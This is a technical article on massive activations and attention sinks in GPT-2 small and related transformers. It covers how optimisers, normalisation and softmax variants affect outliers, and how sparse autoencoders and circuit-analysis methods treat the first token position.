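The problem is clearer in a second set of models, trained for only 40,000 steps. None of the models below has biases in its linear layers. "Shared gain" means that the normalisation step uses one gain for all coordinates, as in the four-way comparison.

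| Optimiser | Normalisation | Attention | Kurtosis | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | LayerNorm | Softmax | 263.7 | 1,104 |
| Adam | LayerNorm | Softmax-1 | 244.7 | 649 |
| Adam | Shared gain | Softmax-1 | 140.0 | 432 |
| OrthoAdam | Shared gain | Softmax-1 | 3.0 | 44 |
| OrthoAdam | Shared gain | Softmax | 323.0 | 726 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | Softmax-1 | 188.4 | 515 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one gain per coordinate | Softmax-1 | 380.9 | 737 |

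Only one combination removes the outliers. Going back to ordinary softmax raises kurtosis from 3.0 to 323.0. Kaul and colleagues say this change restores the first token's dominance, which it does, but it also restores the outliers. The 323.0 is probably the first token's kurtosis, since it is much closer to the 446.4 in the longer runs than to the 20.2 at other tokens.

Giving LayerNorm a separate gain for each coordinate also undoes most of OrthoAdam's benefit. Elhage and colleagues had shown that Adam produces outliers without such gains. With OrthoAdam, the gains seem to produce outliers without Adam's preference for the axes, so either cause may be enough. All of GPT-2 small's LayerNorms have such gains.

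The kurtosis of 323.0 is puzzling under this theory. With a shared gain and a rotated optimiser, nothing in the model should favour any axis. A sink might make one direction dominant, but that direction should be random, and the kurtosis should stay near 3. An incomplete rotation might explain the high value. An MLP's output matrix in GPT-2 small has about 2.4 million weights, and mixing all of them would take a rotation matrix with 5.6 trillion entries, so a practical optimiser has to rotate smaller groups of weights. If it mixes weights only within each coordinate of the residual stream, Adam can still favour those coordinates.

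In a Llama-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone left all four measures of outliers within 1.4% of their values with Adam. Combined with softmax-1, it reduced kurtosis from 435.0 to 4.2 at the first token and from 170.0 to 6.9 elsewhere. OrthoAdam's effect therefore depends even more on softmax-1 here than in the GPT-2-style models.

SOAP, which also runs Adam in rotated axes, gave more encouraging results. It derives the rotation from the gradients and updates it during training. He et al. used it to train OPT-125m, a model of about the same size and design as GPT-2 small, with ordinary LayerNorm and softmax. At the same learning rate, switching from Adam to SOAP reduced kurtosis on their measure from 61.4 to 5.1 and perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. Storing the weights and activations as 8-bit integers raised perplexity to 59.0 for the Adam model but only to 16.4 for the SOAP model.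 Rotating Adam can evidently remove most outliers even with LayerNorm's gains and softmax in place, at least if the rotation follows the gradients.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also argue that the size of massive activations is largely independent of how common sinks are. Their experiments with learning rates don't support that:

| Learning rate | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
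| 0.000075 | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| 0.00015 | 10.7 | 31.8% | 2,251 |
| 0.0003 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 0.0006 | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| 0.0012 | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |

The last two columns rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.97. The paper's stronger evidence for independence comes from changing other parts of training, such as weight decay.

### Long vectors and single coordinates

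An equation from He and colleagues helps separate the effect of sinks from that of the optimiser. Take the vectors of n tokens with d coordinates each, scaled so that the average squared value is 1, and let K be their version of kurtosis. Then

n² · d · K + (sum of squared products between different coordinates) = (sum of squared dot products between all pairs of tokens, each token with itself included)

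A product between two coordinates here means multiplying their values at each token and adding up the results.

The right-hand side depends only on the lengths of the token vectors and the angles between them, so rotation can't change it. It is large when tokens are very similar or when one vector is much longer than the rest. The left-hand side must then be large too, whether because a few coordinates are extreme, which raises K, or because many coordinates are correlated with one another. Rotating the vectors changes how much each of these two terms contributes to the total.

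In a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with Adam, the layer whose kurtosis peaked above 1,000 also had the most similar tokens, with an average similarity above 0.8. He and colleagues note that the argument isn't rigorous, because greater similarity between tokens could make coordinates more correlated without raising kurtosis. But the optimiser can influence which of these happens. On this reading, the sink and the MLPs that support it create a long vector in some direction, and Adam or the gains turn it towards an axis.

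### When the values appear during training

In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) tracked the process during the training of the nine Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers published up to 154 checkpoints per model, from the random starting weights to step 143,000. At the checkpoints they analysed, the researchers divided the largest value in each layer by the median size of the layer's values, averaged over ten texts.

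No model had massive activations at the start. In most middle layers, the ratio then rose quickly at first and more and more slowly until the end of training. In the first few layers and the last one or two, it usually peaked within the first 60,000 steps and then declined. The final ratio was 83 in the smallest model, 2,350 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3,200 in the largest.

A single formula describes both patterns:

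ratio(t) = A · e^(−λx) · log(x) + K,  with x = γt + t₀

The curve rises logarithmically when λ is zero, and peaks and then falls when λ is large. On average across 188 layers, the formula accounts for 98.4% of the variation over time. That is a good fit, but the formula has five adjustable numbers for each layer, and Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues chose it for its shape. They don't establish why the curve has that shape.

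Slowing growth in Pythia and linear growth in OLMo do not necessarily conflict. The Pythia figures are ratios, which grow more slowly if the median value also increases, while the OLMo figures are vector lengths. Most training schedules also lower the learning rate over time. Under Adam, each step is about as large as the learning rate, so lowering it would flatten the growth that Guo and colleagues describe.

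What sustains the growth is also uncertain. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* attributes it to weight decay. But when Sun, Canziani and colleagues turned weight decay off, one model's largest value tripled, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation unless weight decay has different effects early and late in training.

Changing what the residual stream is used for doesn't prevent the extreme values either. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tests models with 160 and 290 million parameters that reserve a protected part of the stream for the final prediction. The usual outlier still formed inside the protected part, in a fixed coordinate at the start token. Pressure to keep that part sparse made the outlier stronger. A sparse vector has few large coordinates, so this pressure itself favours the coordinate axes.

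### Muon and outlier-safe training

Muon, a newer optimiser, avoids Adam's separate treatment of each weight. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) describes the difference. For a weight matrix with averaged gradient M, Muon's update is approximately

O = (M Mᵀ)^(−1/2) · M

If we rotate the axes by R, M becomes MR. The product M Mᵀ stays the same because R Rᵀ is the identity matrix, so the update O becomes OR. Muon therefore behaves like gradient descent under rotation, although it also equalises the size of the update across directions. It is practical for very large models, and developers used a version of it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. But Muon works only on matrices, and developers usually still train embeddings and biases with Adam.

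Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization*, combined Muon with a single gain in each normalisation step and a learned matrix that spreads out large values from the embeddings. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, and its excess kurtosis was 0.04. The changes added about 2% training overhead. When compressed to 4 bits, the model averaged 35.7 across ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam.

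Muon alone did not remove the outliers. The project's page, *Outlier Safe Pre Training* (2025), lists shorter runs on 100 billion tokens in which excess kurtosis was 1,818.56 with Adam and 361.35 with Muon alone, even though the Muon run did not use Adam for the embeddings either. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* also shows considerable outliers with Muon alone in its comparison of activations, although it credits Muon with eliminating privileged bases. This agrees with the OrthoAdam results, where separate gains kept kurtosis high under a rotated optimiser.

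The survey also covers a rival explanation from a method called TWEO, which attributes extreme outliers to weight matrices whose directions line up, regardless of the training data. Adding a penalty on large activations reduced the outliers' size from over 10,000 to below 20. Both explanations could be right, since the optimiser determines which weights line up. In GPT-2 small, the block 3 neurons that write to coordinate 447 have matching signs, which is the kind of alignment TWEO describes.

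### What this implies for GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2's weights but not its training code, so nobody can repeat the original run with a different optimiser. It is safe to assume that OpenAI used Adam, which was already standard and which it had used for the previous GPT model. In these experiments, the closest recreation of GPT-2 is a model that Kaul and colleagues trained with Adam on web text. Like GPT-2, it has biases, learned position embeddings, LayerNorm and softmax. After 40,000 steps, it had a kurtosis of 291.7 and a largest value of 1,676. The ordinary recipe is therefore enough to produce such outliers, without anything peculiar to OpenAI's data or code.

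GPT-2 small's predictions depend on the direction of the large vector at the first position, but not on that direction lying along coordinate 447. This is true of the released weights regardless of how OpenAI trained them. In a randomly rotated but equivalent copy of the model, the vector would be just as long and the same heads would attend to it as strongly, but its largest coordinate would be around 350 instead of 3,000, and its kurtosis would be close to 3.

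It is harder to tell how much Adam contributed to the vector's length. Guo and colleagues' toy models suggest that GPT-2 might have developed a sink without the huge values if OpenAI had trained it with gradient descent instead of Adam. The results also conflict on whether rotating Adam would have been enough to keep the values off the axes, since OrthoAdam failed with LayerNorm but SOAP largely succeeded. Training GPT-2 small's exact architecture with SOAP, and measuring the first position separately from the other tokens, would help settle both questions.

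## How do feature catalogues and circuit studies deal with the first position?

The main feature catalogues for GPT-2 small include the first position, and most of them rescale it so that it doesn't dominate the rest. Circuit studies usually treat attention to that position as a sign that a head is inactive. Both practices are convenient but leave parts of the model unexplained.

Most of these catalogues come from sparse autoencoders, which approximate a residual stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called a dictionary. Training minimises the squared difference between the vector and the sum while limiting how many directions the sum uses. New catalogues for GPT-2 small still appear. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing them, lists one called ICA Lens from November 2026.

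### One vector that outweighs the text

Squared error gives long vectors disproportionate weight. In a text of 128 tokens, the first position's vector might have a length of 3,000, while every other vector differs from the average by about 70. The first position would then contribute 9 million to the total variation, and the other 127 together would contribute about 620,000. An autoencoder could reproduce the first vector perfectly, output the same average vector for every other position, and still explain about 94% of the variance.

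Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found this effect in GPT-2 small. After block 7, a single direction holds 96.7% of the activation variance, but without the first position the largest direction holds 3.9%. Their standard dictionary left 0.4% of the variance unexplained on all tokens but 9.4% on tokens whose activation vectors have ordinary length.

If one direction holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly, then

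error outside that direction ≈ total error / (1 − w)

On their main test texts, w is 0.9685, so the error on everything else is about 14%, or about 32 times the reported 0.44%.

### Include, rescale or drop

Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, released 12 dictionaries of about 25,000 features each, one for the residual stream before each block. The post doesn't mention removing the first position. Commenters who looked at the code say that it divides the squared error by a normalizing term, but they disagree about whether that term is each vector's length or a variance over the batch. Without this division, a vector of length 3,000 adds about 1,800 times as much to the squared error as one of length 70 with the same relative error. Dividing by length would reduce the ratio to about 43, while dividing by a shared variance wouldn't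 change it.

Bloom reports 93% of variance explained after block 7, and Delisle and Tan report 99.6% at the same point. Bloom's code appears to calculate a ratio for each token and then average the ratios, which would give the first position a weight of one in 128. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that Bloom's dictionary is worse.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) subtracts each vector's mean and scales the result to length 1 before it enters the autoencoder. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) does the same. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) scales every input to length √768.

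Scaling stops the first position from outweighing other tokens, but a large coordinate can still dominate that position's vector. If the large coordinate is 3,000 and the others have a standard deviation of 5, the others make up only 0.2% of the squared length. An autoencoder can therefore discard all information about the first word with almost no increase in reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues found that the first position was the easiest to reconstruct. Yet in the layers with huge values, using the reconstruction damaged the prediction there more than predictions elsewhere. They suggest that the large component matters for predictions at other tokens but not for the prediction at its own position.

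Some newer catalogues drop these vectors. Qwen Scope, a 2026 set of dictionaries for the Qwen models, filters out extremely long vectors during training. Delisle and Tan compared several treatments on GPT-2 small:

| Treatment in training | Unexplained, all tokens | Unexplained, ordinary tokens | Model's loss with reconstructed vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long vectors included as they are | 0.43% | 9.4% | 4.114 |
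| All vectors scaled to length 1 | 0.44% | – | 4.129 |
| Dominant direction copied over separately | 0.43% | 9.3% | 4.116 |
| Long vectors left out | 353% | 9.3% | 5.320 |

Leaving out the long vectors hardly improved the fit for ordinary tokens. It also made the dictionary useless at the first position, where its error was above 100%, which is worse than always guessing the average vector. Anyone who inserts such a dictionary into the model has to keep the original vectors at that position.

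### Features for the first position

Dictionaries learn features for the first position, but the best-documented one also fires elsewhere. In Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 small dictionaries, the third most frequently active feature was always a first-position feature. It had nearly the same high value at every first token, but it was active at about 30% of all tokens. They found no pattern in its smaller values at other tokens and guessed that these were interference.

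Delisle and Tan's autoencoder allows 64 active features per token. Although a single feature could represent the dominant direction, about 63 of the 64 were partly aligned with it at tokens with very long vectors, compared with about three at ordinary tokens.

Features that combine in this way can look far more important than they are. Two features that point 45 degrees to either side of a vector of length 3,000 can add up to it, because their sideways parts cancel. Removing one then leaves a sideways error of 1,500, about 20 times the length of an ordinary vector. A ranking by how much the loss rises when each feature is removed will put such features near the top.

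Which features share this role depends mostly on chance. Across several dictionaries trained from different random seeds, only 5.5% of the 50 most important features had a match in another run, compared with 47% of all features. Excluding the first position from the loss used to rank features raised the 5.5% to 70% without retraining. In an editing test, changing five features from the original top 50 never changed whether GPT-2 gave "is" or "are" the higher probability. When the ranking excluded features aligned with the dominant direction, the edit worked in 9% of cases.

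A penalty on the size of feature activations largely prevents the problem, because representing a direction with several features at an angle to it takes a larger total activation than using one feature aligned with it. GPT-2 dictionaries trained with a standard version of this penalty shared nearly all of their top 50 features. Bloom also used such a penalty, so Bloom's release should be less affected.

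### Transcoders

A transcoder imitates an MLP instead of reconstructing the stream. It takes the MLP's input and predicts its output as a sum of a few features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it to minimise

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · (sum of feature activations)

Here TC(x) is the transcoder's output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula doesn't rescale or remove the first position, so that position should dominate the loss in block 3, whose MLP writes the massive value. It should matter much less in blocks whose MLPs add little to its vector. The GPT-2 small case studies centre on blocks 9 and 11, so they don't test the difficult case in block 3.

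Dunefsky and colleagues trace a circuit through an attention head by multiplying each token's attention weight by what the head would copy from that token, then keeping only the largest contributions. The first position will usually drop out because its value vectors are so short. But the method takes the attention weights as given, so the resulting circuit doesn't explain why a head that attends mostly to the first position contributes so little.

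### When an "inactive" head is misleading

Gao and colleagues describe the huge first-position activations as "attention resting states", and circuit studies tend to treat attention to that position the same way. This is a reasonable default for GPT-2 small, but it is easy to apply too broadly. A head that averages 60% of its attention on the first position may be inactive at most tokens and fully active at the few that matter. Even at a single token, a head with 60% of its attention there still produces 40% of its normal output. A head can also be inactive on the chosen prompts but active on other texts, like the Llama head that Guo and colleagues found to be active mainly on code.

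Prompts that begin with the word of interest can also give misleading results. In the middle blocks, LayerNorm leaves almost nothing of the first word in the attention heads' input, so the heads may seem not to use a name that they would have used in the second position. Putting a start token in front avoids this.

Activation patching, a standard test in circuit studies, can make the first position look irrelevant even when the model depends on it. Researchers copy an internal state from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measure how the output changes. If both prompts begin with the same token, their first-position vectors are identical, so copying one over the other has no effect.

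Delisle and Tan ran a more informative test on GPT-2 small. When they replaced each vector's component along the dominant direction with the average over all tokens, the loss rose from 3.929 to 4.728. When they used the average for each position instead, the loss rose only to 3.933. The model therefore relies on this component but uses hardly any information in it beyond position. Part of the first increase may come from ordinary tokens, because including first positions in the average shifts each ordinary token's vector about 40 units in the first-position direction.

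They also removed the direction from the output of block 3's MLP, which writes most of the 3,000, and the loss fell slightly, to 3.913. The same intervention on an early MLP in Llama-3.1-8B raised the loss from 2.600 to 10.910. Unless later blocks write the value back, GPT-2 small seems to predict equally well without it, at least on texts of up to 128 tokens. This is the most direct evidence so far that the finding that Llama models need their massive activations doesn't carry over to GPT-2 small. Measuring attention in the same run would show whether the sink remains after the removal.

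### Dividing up credit for a prediction

Circuit studies also estimate how much each head contributes to the score of the next token. Direct logit attribution divides the head's output by the standard deviation that the final LayerNorm computed for the complete vector, then compares the result with the token embeddings. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* checks this estimate against the actual direct effect, which is found by subtracting the head's output from the vector and running LayerNorm again.

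On 1,000 texts of 512 tokens, the average error in GPT-2 small was 49% of the average size of the real effects, and in the version without LayerNorm it was zero.

The error occurs because removing a head also changes the standard deviation. Suppose the correct token has a score of 50, a head contributes 1 of that, and removing the head makes the standard deviation 1% smaller. The remaining 49 grows to about 49.5, so the head's real effect is 0.5, half of what the shortcut gives.

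The 49% covers only attention heads, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 30% to 66%. It also applies to the correct token's raw score. The error in probabilities may be smaller, because a change in the divisor can shift many scores in the same direction, and softmax cancels the part of the shift they share.

Removing part of a vector can change its standard deviation whether or not any coordinate is extreme, so the 49% doesn't measure the damage done by outliers. Block 12 cancels the massive values before the final LayerNorm, and only one position in 512 had them. The moderate offsets at ordinary tokens may contribute, but nobody seems to have measured how much. The zero error without LayerNorm doesn't isolate the effect of outliers either, because with a constant divisor the shortcut and the real effect are the same calculation, however large the outliers are.

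Some neurons seem to work mainly by changing LayerNorm's divisor. In GPT-2 Medium, three neurons in the last MLP add about the same amount to every token's score, and softmax cancels this shared amount. Yet holding the neurons at their average values makes predictions worse, an effect that disappears in the model without LayerNorm. Direct logit attribution would assign these neurons almost no effect, even though they influence the model's confidence.

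### What would count as an explanation?

Being able to predict when an anomaly occurs is a weak standard for explaining it. GPT-2 small's massive values meet this standard because they appear at the first position of every text, a pattern that a dictionary feature labelled "first position" captures. How strongly a particular token attends to the sink is harder to predict, but Delisle and Tan could predict about 90% of the variation from the part of the vector outside the dominant direction, and none of it from the dominant direction itself.

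A stricter standard is to derive the anomaly from the weights. Ran-Milo and colleagues did this for only part of the sink. Transcoders could help with the MLP steps, because the connection strength between two of their features depends only on weights. They can't help derive the attention pattern as long as the method takes it as given.

Explaining why training produced the anomaly requires experiments that retrain the model with a different optimiser, architecture or loss. Even a complete dictionary of the finished model would not show what would have happened under those changes.

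A catalogue that drops the first position doesn't meet the weakest standard. It might list everything a head can copy, but it would lack the attention target that lets the head stop copying. This omission matters for claims such as "no part of this network does X", because a feature may cause a problem only when a head moves its attention away from the sink.

Filling much of this gap would take little compute. The first token attends only to itself, so GPT-2 small has 50,257 possible first-position vectors after each block, or about 600,000 across its 12 blocks. A laptop could compute them all, and this is the only position where a complete enumeration is practical. Describing how later tokens use the position is harder, because their queries depend on the rest of the text.
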